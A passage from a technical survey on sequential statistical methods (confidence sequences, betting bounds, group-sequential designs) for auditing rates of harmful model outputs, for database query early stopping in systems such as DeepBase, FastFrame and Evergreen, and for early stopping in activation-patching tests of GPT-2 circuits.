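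The choice of method affects the number of records needed more than continuous checking does. The mixture needs only a quarter more records than the fixed Hoeffding interval, but 2.4 times as many as the textbook interval. At equal sample sizes, it is about 1.55 times as wide as the textbook interval. This ratio is consistent with Howard and colleagues' finding that a related mixture stayed within twice the textbook width over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

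The widths in the table depend only on the number of records, not on the scores. An auditor who only wants a half-width of 0.05 therefore knows the sample size in advance and doesn't need a confidence sequence. Continuous checking is useful when the decision to stop depends on the results. Suppose the operator tolerates a false alarm share of 10% and the true share is 20%. If the estimate stays close to the truth, the mixture tuned for 920 records excludes 10% after about 260 records. An auditor who planned a fixed Hoeffding interval with a half-width of 0.05 would label all 738.

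The bounds of Howard and colleagues also allow the true rate to change during the audit, but the interval then covers the average rate so far, not the current rate. If a harmful-behaviour rate jumps from 1% to 5% after 10,000 records, the average is still only about 1.4% after another 1,000. When the rate can change, an auditor should not keep only the values contained in all earlier intervals, because the average can change as records are added.

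### Keeping every mean whose bettor has not grown rich

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas turn the betting argument for tests into a method of estimation. For every candidate mean $m$ between 0 and 1, a separate bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the true mean is something else. After $n$ scores $X_1,\ldots,X_n$, the capital is

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i\,(X_i-m)\bigr)$$

The bettor chooses $\lambda_i$ before seeing $X_i$, positive to bet on a high score and negative to bet on a low one, and never stakes more than the current capital. If the true mean is $m$, the expected value of $X_i-m$ is zero, so every bet is fair. The 95% confidence set contains every candidate whose bettor has capital below 20.

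No correction for multiple comparisons is necessary, even with infinitely many bettors. The set misses the true mean only if the wealth of the bettor at the true mean reaches 20, and by Ville's inequality the chance of that is at most 5%. All the other bettors are betting against false values of the mean, so when one of them reaches 20, the set correctly excludes a false value.

To get both a lower and an upper limit, each bettor splits the capital in two and bets on higher scores with one part and on lower scores with the other. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a stake of about

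$$\lambda_i = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{\hat\sigma_{i-1}^2\; i\,\ln(i+1)}}$$

where $\hat\sigma_{i-1}^2$ is the variance of the scores so far. They cap the stake so that no single score can take more than half, or three quarters, of the capital.

Betting works well for rare events because of the variance in this formula. Hoeffding's interval has the same width for a sample of all zeros as for an even mix of zeros and ones, because its width is based on the worst case. But if nearly all scores are close together, a bettor can safely stake more and rule out a false candidate sooner. For yes-or-no labels with rate $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. In large samples, the number of records a variance-adaptive interval needs for a given width is proportional to the variance, so at a rate of 10% it needs about 36% as many as Hoeffding's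 interval. Asiaee measured savings of 10 to 30 times in experiments where the scores varied little.

### Certifying that a rate is below 1%

Suppose an auditor wants to show with 95% confidence that a model behaves harmfully in fewer than 1% of conversations. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of $n$ harmless conversations in a row would be $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n$ = 299. A test with a fixed sample size therefore needs 299 conversations, all of them harmless. A one-sided bound from Hoeffding's inequality would need 14,979.

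A bettor against the 1% candidate can match the fixed test by betting all their capital that each record is harmless. Each harmless record multiplies the capital by 1/0.99, so it passes 20 after 299 of them. Bettors against higher candidates gain more per record, so the audit excludes those rates too. But a single harmful record permanently reduces the capital to zero.

Even models that meet the standard often produce at least one harmful record in 299. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance that 299 records contain no harmful one is only 22%.

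Bettors therefore keep some capital in reserve. If the bettor risks half of it on each record, a harmless record multiplies the capital by about 1.005, and certification takes 595 harmless records instead of 299. A harmful record halves the capital, and it takes 138 more harmless records to restore it. Risking half the capital is the same as using the likelihood ratio of a 0.5% rate to a 1% rate, so it is the best stake if the true rate is 0.5%. A bettor who is unsure of the rate can also divide the initial capital between two strategies and track their combined capital.

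| Strategy | Best if the true rate is | Records needed, none harmful | Records needed, one harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk everything | 0 | 299 | never certifies |
| Risk three quarters | 0.25% | 397 | 582 |
| Risk half | 0.5% | 595 | 734 |
| Half the capital risks everything, half risks half | | 352 | 871 |
| Fixed test that allows this number of harmful records | | 299 | 473 |

The two figures in the last row come from different tests, and the auditor has to choose one test before seeing any data. An auditor who plans to sample 299 records, finds a harmful one and then extends the sample to 473 is peeking, whereas the bettor can continue after any result.

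These calculations assume the labels are correct. If reviewers recognise only 80% of harmful records, a 1% limit on the labelled rate implies a 1.25% limit on the actual rate.

### Sampling from a finite log

An audit of past traffic often samples from a log of known length and never draws the same record twice, so each record drawn provides information about those that remain. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, treat the log as fixed, so the only randomness is the order in which the auditor reads it. They therefore need no assumptions about how users generated the records, but the result applies only to that log, not to later traffic.

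The betting method needs one change. If a log of $N$ records has a mean of $m$, then before record $i$ the mean of the unread records must be

$$m_i = \frac{N m-\sum_{j<i}X_j}{N-i+1}$$

and the bettor uses $m_i$ in place of $m$. As *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) explains, the same substitution works for any confidence sequence for bounded data.

In a log of 1,000 records, a rate of 1% means 10 harmful ones. After 200 harmless records, all 10 would have to be among the remaining 800, a rate of 1.25%, so the next harmless record is stronger evidence than the first. The bettor who risks everything certifies a rate below 1% after 258 harmless records instead of 299. This takes 155 records in a log of 200 and 298 in a log of 100,000, so the reduction is tiny for a long log.

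The gain from sampling without replacement is larger when the auditor has to read a large part of the log. A refinement of Hoeffding's inequality that Macke and colleagues use multiplies the squared half-width by $1-(n-1)/N$. For a log of 1,000 records, a fixed interval with a half-width of 0.05 then requires 425 records instead of 738. An auditor who does not know the length of the log can leave out this correction, which only makes the interval wider. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) cites Hoeffding's proof that the ordinary inequality still holds without replacement.

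An auditor can also construct the sequence with a Bayesian method, by assigning a prior probability to each possible number of harmful records in the log and updating it after each label. A 95% confidence sequence consists of every number whose probability is still more than a twentieth of its prior value. This coverage holds in the frequentist sense for any prior that gives every number some probability, and a poor prior only makes the intervals wider. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas illustrate the method with an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls, where 61 draws were enough to conclude that most of the balls were green.

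### Sampling suspicious records more often

If harmful records are rare, an auditor may prefer to read the ones that a probe scored highly. The plain average of such a sample overestimates the rate. To correct this, the auditor can weight each record by its probability under uniform sampling divided by the probability with which it was actually drawn. Asiaee draws some records uniformly and the rest from any distribution the auditor chooses. The uniform draws keep the weights from becoming very large. The auditor may change the other distribution during the audit, as long as each choice is made before the next label is seen.

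For example, suppose a probe marks 10% of a log as suspicious. On each draw, the auditor flips a coin to decide whether to sample from the whole log or only from the suspicious part. Suspicious records then make up 55% of the draws and get a weight of 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. The others make up 45% and get a weight of 0.9/0.45 = 2. If 9% of the suspicious records and 0.1% of the others are harmful, the true rate is 0.99%. The draws would average about 5% without the weights and 0.99% with them.

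In this example, weighting reduces the variance of a single observation to about a third of its value under uniform sampling. A Hoeffding interval does not benefit because its width depends on the range of the scores, not their variance, and the range is now 0 to 2. The interval becomes twice as wide, and a half-width of 0.05 requires 2,952 records instead of 738. A betting interval adapts to the lower variance.

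Even with betting, weighting can slow certification. The bettor has to allow for a weight of 2, so a harmless record earns only half as much, and a clean sample needs 598 records instead of 299. But even if the bettor risks everything, a harmful record from the suspicious part takes only about 9% of the capital, and about 18 harmless records recover the loss. A harmful record from the rest of the log still takes all of that bettor's capital. Asiaee found a similar tradeoff. Adaptive sampling was better for finding failures, but in one experiment it doubled the number of observations needed to certify an explanation that was already very accurate.

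### A few planned looks

Group-sequential designs, which are standard in clinical trials, fall between testing once and testing continuously. Investigators fix a maximum sample size, a small number of looks at the data and a stopping threshold for each look, as in Pocock's design. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Ham, Jasin and Zhao, 2026) recommends these designs when the budget or protocol limits the sample size, and anytime-valid tests when data are plentiful and monitoring has no end date.

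Pocock's limits are equally strict at every look, while O'Brien-Fleming limits are very strict at first and close to an ordinary test at the end. A spending function makes the timing of looks more flexible by specifying how much of the error probability investigators may have used by the time a given fraction of the data has arrived. For example, *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (2026) uses $\alpha t^{\rho}$, where $t$ is that fraction. With $\rho = 2$, a quarter of the error probability is available by the halfway point. The design also has a lower limit, at which investigators stop because success has become unlikely.

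These designs often need fewer records than a confidence sequence. With five looks, Pocock's level of 1.58% per look gives an interval that extends 2.41 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the worst case, reaching a half-width of 0.05 takes 583 records with five looks and 653 with ten, compared with 385 for a single look and 920 for the tuned mixture. The figures for planned looks rely on the normal approximation, which is poor for very rare events.

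An anytime-valid test can have much less power than a fixed-sample test with the same number of observations. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) compares the two at the 1% level. With 2,676 observations, the fixed-sample test has 95% power and the anytime-valid test has 73%. An investigator who cannot collect more observations would therefore miss 27% of the true effects with the anytime-valid test, instead of 5%.

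An anytime-valid test can make up for this if more data are available. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) considers trials that compare how long patients survive. With ten looks and 80% power, an O'Brien-Fleming design must allow for up to 205 deaths or other events, and a Pocock design for up to 245. If the result is still unclear at the maximum, the error probability is used up and the trial has failed. This happens 20% of the time even when the treatment works. The anytime-valid test has no maximum, so the investigators can continue. Like Wald's test, the anytime-valid tests in *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) may need more data than a fixed-sample test but often stop early.

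A group-sequential design has an advantage over anytime-valid bounds because its maximum sample size is fixed in advance, so it does not have to reserve any error probability for data beyond that size. Checking less often is not in itself an advantage. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) cites a proof by Silva and Kulldorff that for every group-sequential test there is a test with continuous checking that can stop sooner. A group-sequential design is therefore the better choice for an audit with a fixed budget where specialists return labels in four or five batches. It is unsuitable if the operator may want to extend the audit after seeing the results.

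The schedule for spending the error probability also affects the sample size. Ham and colleagues searched by computer for the limits that minimise the average sample size when there is a real effect. Their designs used 5–10% fewer observations than the Pocock and Lan-DeMets designs and 25–35% fewer than O'Brien-Fleming. The best limits usually spent much of the error probability at the early looks. This early spending isn't wasted as it is in Asiaee's schedule, because the first look in a group-sequential design comes when there are already enough data to reject the null hypothesis.

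Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, combine a planned sample size with continuous checking. At each step, they calculate the probability that an ordinary fixed-sample test would reject the null hypothesis at its full size, assuming that the null is true for all the data still to come. They stop and reject when this probability reaches a threshold. Suppose the fixed test has a level of 4% and the threshold is 80%. If the null is true, the predicted probability starts at 4% and its expected next value always equals its current value, so the chance that it ever reaches 80% is at most 4/80, or 5%. At the planned size the probability is either 0 or 1, so the procedure rejects whenever the 4% test would. It therefore keeps all the power of the 4% test and can stop at any earlier record, while the total rate of false rejections stays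 within 5%.

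## Database systems that stop a query once the answer is precise enough

Databases offered running answers with error bounds long before anyone applied such bounds to neural networks. A traditional database reads every matching record before it returns an average, which can be slow on a large table. *Online Aggregation* (Hellerstein, Haas and Wang, 1997) proposed reading the records in random order and showing the average so far, with a confidence interval that narrows as more records arrive. The user can stop the query at any time. Course slides about the system by Fashing and President, also titled *Online Aggregation*, show the display for a query on course grades, with an average of 2.6336, a confidence level of 95%, an interval of 0.065 and the query 14% done. Halving that interval would require reading about 39% of the records, and many users would stop before then.

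Haas and Hellerstein (1999), in *Ripple Joins for Online Aggregation*, extended the method to queries that combine several tables. Their algorithms minimise the time until the estimate is acceptably precise, rather than the time to finish the query. Database vendors were slow to adopt these methods. Hellerstein, Haas and Wang (2007), in *Online Aggregation 10-Year Feedback*, blamed customers' aversion to statistics and the cost of rewriting a commercial database engine.

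The system offered approximate intervals based on the normal distribution and conservative ones based on Hoeffding's inequality. Both are vulnerable to peeking, but stopping only because the interval is narrow enough does little harm, since its width depends mostly on the number of records.

### Asking which units track a concept

*DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) brought early stopping to queries about the inside of neural networks. Researchers often want to know whether a unit tracks a concept, for example whether its activation rises whenever the network reads a noun. Published studies of this kind came with their own scripts, hundreds or thousands of lines long. Sellam and colleagues noticed that the underlying calculation was nearly always the same, so they built a system that treats it as a database query.

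The user gives DeepBase a network, a collection of texts and a set of hypothesis functions, which label every character or word. For example, a function for the SQL keyword SELECT outputs 1 for each of the word's six letters and 0 everywhere else. DeepBase runs the network over the texts and scores how closely the activations match the labels. The score can be the correlation between one unit and one hypothesis, or the accuracy of a probe, here a logistic regression trained to predict the labels from a group of units.

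The work grows with the product of the numbers of records, units and hypotheses. Even storing the activations is a problem. Sellam and colleagues give the example of a small network with 128 units, whose activations on 6.2 million characters take up 3.1 gigabytes. One layer of a language model with 4,096 activations per token would need about 100 gigabytes for 6.2 million tokens.

DeepBase avoids most of this work by reading the records in shuffled order, in blocks of 512. For each block, it runs the network, applies the hypothesis functions, and updates every score along with an estimate of its error. When a score's estimated error falls below a user-set threshold, DeepBase stops updating that score. When all the scores have converged, it stops reading, so the remaining records need no forward passes. In the benchmark, the threshold was 0.025 at 95% confidence for correlations and 0.01 for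 logistic regression.

### Which part of the speed-up came from stopping

For the benchmark, Sellam and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character of an SQL query. The default setting had 512 units, 190 hypotheses derived from the grammar of SQL, and 29,696 records of 30 characters each. They compared DeepBase with an ordinary Python program and with MADLib, a library that runs statistical calculations inside a PostgreSQL database. DeepBase was on average 72 times faster than the Python program (at most 96 times) and 200 times faster than MADLib (at most 419 times).

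The paper's abstract gives the speed-up over Python as "up to 72×", but the results report a maximum of 96×. The results are probably more reliable, because they give the average and the maximum separately, and the abstract seems to present the average as a maximum. Both figures depend on the size of the dataset. The number of records needed for a given precision hardly changes as the dataset grows, so a larger dataset slows the baselines but barely affects DeepBase, and the speed-up grows with the dataset.

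DeepBase also contains several optimisations that have nothing to do with stopping. Sellam and colleagues added them one at a time, which shows how much each contributed:

| Change | Effect for correlation | Effect for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Training the classifiers for all hypotheses together | not used | considerable gain |
| Early stopping, with all activations computed beforehand | most of the gain | none |
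| Computing activations only for the blocks actually read | smaller further gain | 6 times faster on average, up to 11 |
| Reusing stored hypothesis labels from an earlier run | 1.9 times faster on average | 12.4 times faster on average |

Correlation has to be calculated separately for every pair of unit and hypothesis, so the calculation takes most of the time, and stopping early shortens it. With logistic regression, most of the time goes into running the network and labelling the text, so stopping early saves almost nothing if a program does both for the whole dataset before the first check. An auditor who collects every label before applying a sequential test also saves almost nothing.

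Early stopping did not help in a second experiment, in which Sellam and colleagues repeated an earlier study of whether the activations of an English-to-German translation network reveal parts of speech. The dataset had only about 6,000 sentences, so the classifier needed many passes over all of it. DeepBase still finished in 55 minutes, compared with 70 for the original scripts, because it computed the activations once and reused them, while the scripts reran the translation network on every pass.

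### What the error estimate covers

Sellam and colleagues do not promise a formal error guarantee. They let each measure report its own error estimate, because good bounds do not exist for every measure. For correlation, DeepBase uses a standard fixed-sample interval and recalculates it after each block. With an estimated correlation $r$ from $n$ independent observations, the half-width is approximately

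$$\frac{1.96\,(1-r^2)}{\sqrt n}$$

Repeated checking does little damage here, unlike the peeking that ruined the fixed-sample tests on leaderboards. The stopping rule depends only on the interval's width, which depends on the data only through $r$. For a true correlation of 0.5, the half-width reaches 0.025 at about 3,460 observations. An estimate of 0.52 would end the run at about 3,270, and an estimate of 0.48 at about 3,640. Chance therefore has little effect on the stopping point or the error rate. Peeking can still inflate the error rate if a user watches the scores and stops when an interesting unit appears, which DeepBase permits after any block.

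A larger problem is deciding what counts as an independent observation. A block of 512 records contains 15,360 characters, but the characters within a record are closely related. A hypothesis such as "this character is inside a WHERE clause" stays at 1 for long stretches, and a unit that tracks it also changes slowly. If every character were independent, the half-width after one block would be at most 0.016, and every correlation would already meet the threshold. In the worst case, each record counts as only one observation, and the half-width after one block is 0.087 for a correlation near zero. The effective number of observations lies between these extremes and differs from one hypothesis to the next.

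In the largest setting, DeepBase calculated correlations for 194,560 pairs of units and hypotheses. If every interval had exactly 95% coverage, about 9,700 would miss the true value. A Bonferroni correction for that many pairs replaces 1.96 in the formula with about 5.15, which requires nearly seven times as many independent observations. The next table shows what this would mean for the default dataset of 29,696 records, assuming a true correlation near zero and allowing for sampling without replacement.

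| What counts as one observation | Records needed, one pair | Records needed, all 194,560 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A character | 200 (0.7% of the data) | 1,350 (4.5%) |
| A whole record | 5,100 (17%) | 17,500 (59%) |

A corrected version of DeepBase would therefore still stop early, but in the worst case it would save less than half of the reading.

Whether users need the correction depends on how they use the scores. If all the true correlations were zero and each interval had a half-width of 0.025, the largest of the 194,560 estimates would be about 0.06. Sellam and colleagues give an example query for units with a correlation above 0.8, which chance alone will not produce. The number of comparisons matters more to someone who wants to rank units with similar scores or claim that a weak correlation is real.

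DeepBase's stopping rule for logistic regression is weaker. It compares the classifier's current score on held-out data with its average over a recent window, and stops when the difference is below 0.01. A small difference shows that the score is changing slowly, but not that it is close to its final value. For example, if the window covers four batches and the score rises by 0.003 with every batch, the difference is below 0.01 and training stops, although another 20 batches at that rate would have raised the score by 0.06. Stopping too early makes a concept look harder to read from the activations than it is, which could lead someone choosing a probe to reject a good one.

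A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Sellam and colleagues tested this with a small network that read strings of nested parentheses, in which digits gave the current depth of nesting. They trained four of its 16 units to follow a chosen hypothesis, used DeepBase to select high-scoring units, and then changed single characters in the input to see whether those units reacted as the hypothesis predicted. The units selected for detecting parentheses did, but those selected for detecting "nesting level 4" did not. They had apparently learned to recognise the character 4, which appears at that level. More data would have narrowed the interval around their score without revealing the mistake.

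### Shrinking the error budget each round

Macke and colleagues give formal guarantees for queries that stop when the data look decisive. Their database, FastFrame, reads shuffled records in rounds. It divides a total error probability $\delta$ among the rounds by the same schedule that Asiaee applies to single records, so round $k$ gets $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$. They preferred this method to tighter confidence sequences because it works with any fixed-sample interval that is valid at every sample size, while the confidence sequences available at the time ignored the variance of the data.

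They set $\delta$ to $10^{-15}$ because they expected database users to want answers that are never wrong in practice. When $\delta$ is this small, repeated checks increase the number of records needed by a relatively small proportion. By round 100, the shrinking error budget has multiplied the number of records that Hoeffding's inequality requires by 1.28 if $\delta$ is $10^{-15}$, and by 3.6 if $\delta$ is 5%. As a result, the stricter $\delta$ requires only about 3.4 times as many records as the looser one at that round. An operator with thousands of monitors, each of which needs a tiny error probability anyway, would therefore need proportionally few extra records to check often.

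Macke and colleagues tested nine queries on a table of flight records, which they had copied five times over to reach 606 million rows. They compared intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality with their own, which adapt to the variance. All the approximate answers were correct or within the requested tolerance, as one would expect at this setting. The time saved varied enormously, as these seven queries show:

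| Query | Time for an exact answer | Speed-up, Hoeffding | Speed-up, variance-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which airlines have an average delay above zero? | 46 s | 268 | 5,135 |
| What is the average delay at Chicago O'Hare, within 50%? | 21 s | 62 | 3,093 |
| Is the average delay at O'Hare above 10 minutes? | 21 s | 13 | 957 |
| Which airline has the longest average delay? | 47 s | 1.2 | 158 |
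| Which airport has the longest average delay? | 49 s | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Which airports have a negative average delay? | 49 s | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| In what order do the days of the week rank for one airline? | 30 s | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The easy queries compare averages with a distant threshold or tolerate a large error. The hard ones involve nearly equal averages or airports with few flights. Macke and colleagues also varied the threshold in the airline query, and the amount of data read jumped whenever the threshold came close to an airline's true average. An audit of a probe similarly needs more data when the true share of false alarms is near the tolerated limit.

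In one case, a stopping rule made a query slower. The Hoeffding version had to read the whole table to find airports with a negative average delay, and it took 102 seconds, compared with 49 for the exact query, because it kept recalculating intervals. This overhead matters when reading a record takes almost no time, as in an in-memory database. It would be negligible compared with the time needed to run a forward pass of a large model or get a human label.

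Part of the gain came from a method that Macke and colleagues call range trimming. A bound on an average has to allow for values missing from the sample, so it usually depends on the smallest and largest possible values. Suppose the longest delay in the table is 24 hours, but the sample for a small airport contains no delay over two hours. An ordinary interval allows for 24-hour delays in both its limits, but the lower limit doesn't need to, because an unseen long delay could only raise the true average. Range trimming therefore calculates the lower limit as if the largest value seen so far were the maximum, and the upper limit as if the smallest value seen so far were the minimum. It roughly doubled the speed of queries that were waiting for small groups.

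The method requires a minimum and a maximum value in advance. A database can record them when it loads a table, but finding the range of a unit's activations would take the forward passes that sampling is meant to avoid. Some architectures have a fixed range by design. The recurrent units that DeepBase examined always have outputs between −1 and 1. A probe's score is also bounded if it is a probability. Most language models have unbounded activations, so an auditor would have to cap them and accept an answer about the capped values.

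### When every record needs a language-model call

*EVERGREEN* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking statements that a language model has made about a large collection of text, such as "the majority of reviews are positive". A second language model must read each review to classify it, so the compute needed for a check depends on how many reviews it reads. This is close to a sampling audit in which a language model labels a probe's alarms, although the paper worked with restaurant reviews and customer-support conversations and used no activations.

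Evergreen first looks for ways to stop early with certainty. One counterexample is enough to refute a statement about all reviews, and one example is enough to confirm that a certain kind of review exists. A statement about a majority is confirmed once more than half of the whole collection has qualified. If 70% of 1,600 reviews are positive, that happens after about 1,140 reviews, which saves less than a third of the calls.

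Otherwise, Evergreen uses the betting confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas and stops once the interval lies entirely above or below the threshold. In the same example, a bettor who used the ideal stake from the start would establish the majority after about 45 reviews on average. The real strategy needs more reviews because it has to learn its stake. With 55% positive reviews, even the ideal bettor would need about 740.

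Many statements require several estimates, which must share an error budget of 5%. One test collection contained reviews of 62 McDonald's restaurants. If the number of groups is known in advance, Evergreen divides the budget equally, which leaves each restaurant about 0.08%. Otherwise, it gives half of the budget to the first group, a quarter to the second, and so on. This works for any number of groups but leaves almost nothing for later ones. For bounds like Hoeffding's, equal division would roughly double the number of reviews needed per restaurant, while the halving schedule would multiply the number needed for the last restaurant by more than 12. A provider that opens a new monitor for each new account would face the same difficulty, and would do better with a schedule that shrinks more slowly, such as the one Macke and colleagues use for rounds.

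Finding examples quickly and estimating a share require different reading orders. Evergreen can sort the reviews by relevance, which helps when a few examples are enough to confirm a statement. But a confidence sequence requires a random order, because the most relevant reviews are not typical of the rest. For each estimate, Evergreen therefore sorts the reviews if a few examples would confirm the statement and shuffles them for most other statements. This choice assumes that the statement is probably true. If someone claims that a review mentions a certain dish and none does, Evergreen reads the entire collection in order of relevance before rejecting the claim.

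Lee and colleagues tested 32 statements, half of them true, on six collections of 1,197 to 3,167 texts. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reader, all the optimisations together reduced the average cost of checking a statement from $15.88 to $5.05. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged statements that were false with the share of false statements that the system flagged, stayed at 0.94. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the cost fell from $3.23 to $1.01 and the F1 score stayed at 0.88.

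Lee and colleagues measured the effect of each optimisation by switching them off one at a time in tests with Haiku. The typical cost rose by a factor of 9.5 without early stopping, about 3 without confidence sequences, and 1.8 without sorting. The 9.5 includes the effects of the other two optimisations, because they only help if the system can stop early. It is also much larger than the overall saving of about 3 times, because it is an average of ratios over only the statements where early stopping applies. Statements about rankings, for instance, often require the exact share for every group, so they need as many calls as before, and they make up a large part of the total cost.

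These experiments provide little evidence about whether the 5% error limit held, because 32 statements with three trials each are too few to measure an error rate that small. The guarantee depends on the theorem, which applies to the labels the language model assigns, and those labels may be wrong.

In one test, Evergreen checked a true statement that no review of a certain restaurant mentioned vegan options. It reached the right verdict when it stopped early and the wrong one when it read every review, because the model eventually mislabelled a review as a counterexample. If a model makes this mistake once in 1,000 reviews, the probability of at least one mistake is 80% over 1,600 reviews but only 6% over 60. Stopping early avoided the error by chance, and Lee and colleagues point out that sampling can miss a genuine counterexample in the same way.

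### Rare records and extreme values

Evergreen explicitly accepts that risk. When it uses a confidence sequence to check a statement about all reviews, it confirms the statement once the entire interval for the share of reviews that fit it lies above 95%. This requires at least about 59 reviews without a counterexample, and a collection of 1,600 could still contain up to 80 counterexamples. That is good enough for "nearly all customers were satisfied", but not for an auditor who wants to know whether a model ever revealed a dangerous recipe. If exactly one of 1,600 records is harmful, an auditor who samples at random has to read 1,520 records to have a 95% chance of finding it, because the chance equals the share of records read.

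Rare groups also slow down database queries. When Macke and colleagues asked for the average delay at airports with very few flights, the system had to read all the data. For queries that cover many groups, FastFrame keeps an index of which blocks of records contain which groups, and skips blocks that contain only groups whose answer is already clear. This made the variance-adaptive version more than five times as fast at finding the airport with the longest delays. Without the index, it was hardly faster than an exact query. In an audit, an operator could similarly use readily available information, such as account type, to find more records of a rare kind.

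DeepBase can have the same problem. If a concept appears in one record out of 5,000, the chance that a block of 512 contains no example of it is 90%. The correlation interval assumes roughly normal data and does not indicate that examples are missing, so a score can appear to have converged before the network has processed any. This would be a serious fault in a search for units that respond to rare misuse. The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of positive examples before DeepBase stops updating any score.

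Some questions are about extreme values. For example, researchers often look for the ten inputs that activate a unit most strongly to find out what it responds to. A random tenth of the data has a 10% chance of containing the strongest input and about a one in ten billion chance of containing all ten. A confidence interval for the average activation does not help find them, because a few extreme inputs hardly affect the average.

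*Sampling for Deep Learning Model Diagnosis* (2020) improves on random sampling for diagnosing why a model makes mistakes. Its method selects more inputs near the boundary between two of the model's classes, where mistakes are common. Unweighted averages over this sample don't describe the whole dataset, so an auditor would have to weight the records.

*DeepEverest* (2021) gives exact answers to questions about the strongest activations without running the network on every input for each query. For each unit, it builds an index that sorts the inputs into groups by activation strength and stores only each input's group. To answer a query, it runs the network on the most promising groups first and stops when no input in the remaining groups could enter the top ten. Stopping early adds no probability of error, because the index limits how strongly the remaining inputs can activate the units.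 Building the index requires running the network over the whole dataset once. That can be worthwhile for a fixed dataset that researchers will query many times, but new traffic has no index until the model has processed it.

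## Experiments that stop testing explanations of model internals early

DeepBase measures how closely a unit tracks a concept, but a unit can track a concept without affecting the network's output. To test whether it does affect the output, researchers change the unit's activation, run the network again and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Each run takes a forward pass, so stopping these tests early saves computation.

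### Copying activations from one run into another

A common test case is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, correctly continues it with "Mary". Researchers explain this behaviour with a circuit, a small set of components that supposedly produces it. These are usually attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads.

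To test a circuit, a researcher runs the model on this clean prompt and on a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the activations of the circuit's heads with their values from the clean run. If those heads carry the relevant information, the model should prefer "Mary" again. If $g$ measures how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John", the recovery score is

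$$\Delta=\frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. For example, if the preference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 2.6 after the copying, the circuit recovers 90% of the clean behaviour.

This method, called activation patching, is too slow to test every connection in a model one by one. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a faster method, attribution patching, that estimates the effect of every connection from a single forward and backward pass. The estimates are less accurate, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) improves them by patching some components exactly. These shortcuts help find a circuit, and early stopping then reduces the number of prompts needed to test it.

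### A stopping rule for explanations

Asiaee asks the auditor to declare a population of inputs, a population of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The claim is about the average score over both populations. The auditor repeatedly draws a random input and intervention, computes the score and updates a confidence sequence, stopping when the sequence's lower limit reaches a target such as 90%. If the budget runs out first, the explanation remains uncertified, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

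Asiaee first tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with over 98% accuracy. The explanation was a simplified network that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced some of the kept units' activations on one image with their activations on another, in both the full and the simplified network, and checked whether they still predicted the same digit.

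The second experiment applied activation patching to GPT-2 Small, with circuits of 3 to 13 heads. The table shows how many samples it took to certify some of the explanations with 95% confidence. The MNIST results are for light swapping, where each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced.

| Explanation | Estimated score | Target | Samples, betting | Samples, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 256 units with the highest variance | 99.0% | 90% | 64 | 1,141 |
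| The same | 99.0% | 95% | 252 | 6,888 |
| MNIST, 256 units after merging | 98.4% | 90% | 93 | 1,219 |
| MNIST, 128 units with the highest variance | 91.7% | 90% | 4,725 | over 10,000 |
| GPT-2, 13 heads | 97.2% | 90% | 102 | 1,875 |
| The same | 97.2% | 95% | 357 | over 2,000 |
| GPT-2, 7 heads | 95.9% | 95% | 1,545 | over 2,000 |
| GPT-2, 3 heads | 96.4% | 90% | 110 | over 2,000 |

Asiaee counts each sample as one forward pass, but a recovery score compares three runs. The 102 samples for the 13-head circuit therefore take about 306 runs, unless the clean and corrupted results are already stored. The ratio between the two columns stays the same.

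When each unit had a 50% chance of being replaced, the best simplified network agreed with the full network 69% of the time, far below 90%. Setting the dropped units to zero gave about 10% agreement, no better than guessing among ten digits.

### Where the savings come from

The betting bounds needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples than the Hoeffding bounds, but much of that difference comes from the wasteful spending schedule in Asiaee's Hoeffding bounds. For the explanation with a score of 99%, the tuned normal mixture of Howard and colleagues, which also ignores the variance, would need about 280 samples instead of 1,141. Better use of the error probability and adapting to the low variance therefore each reduce the number of samples by a factor of about four.

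He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared against a stronger baseline in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. In small networks with success rates just above 90%, a Hoeffding-type sequence needed 2.1 to 2.5 times as many samples as one designed for yes-or-no outcomes. This is close to the ratio expected from the variances, since the variance at a 90% success rate is 36% of the worst case.

The betting strategy can't stop before 64 samples. Asiaee also compared the full network with itself, and certifying 90% agreement still took 64 samples even though the agreement was perfect. The strategy caps its bets so that each agreement multiplies the capital by at most 1.05, and it takes 62 such gains to reach 20. Smaller opening bets add two more samples. Betting all the capital each time would take only 29.

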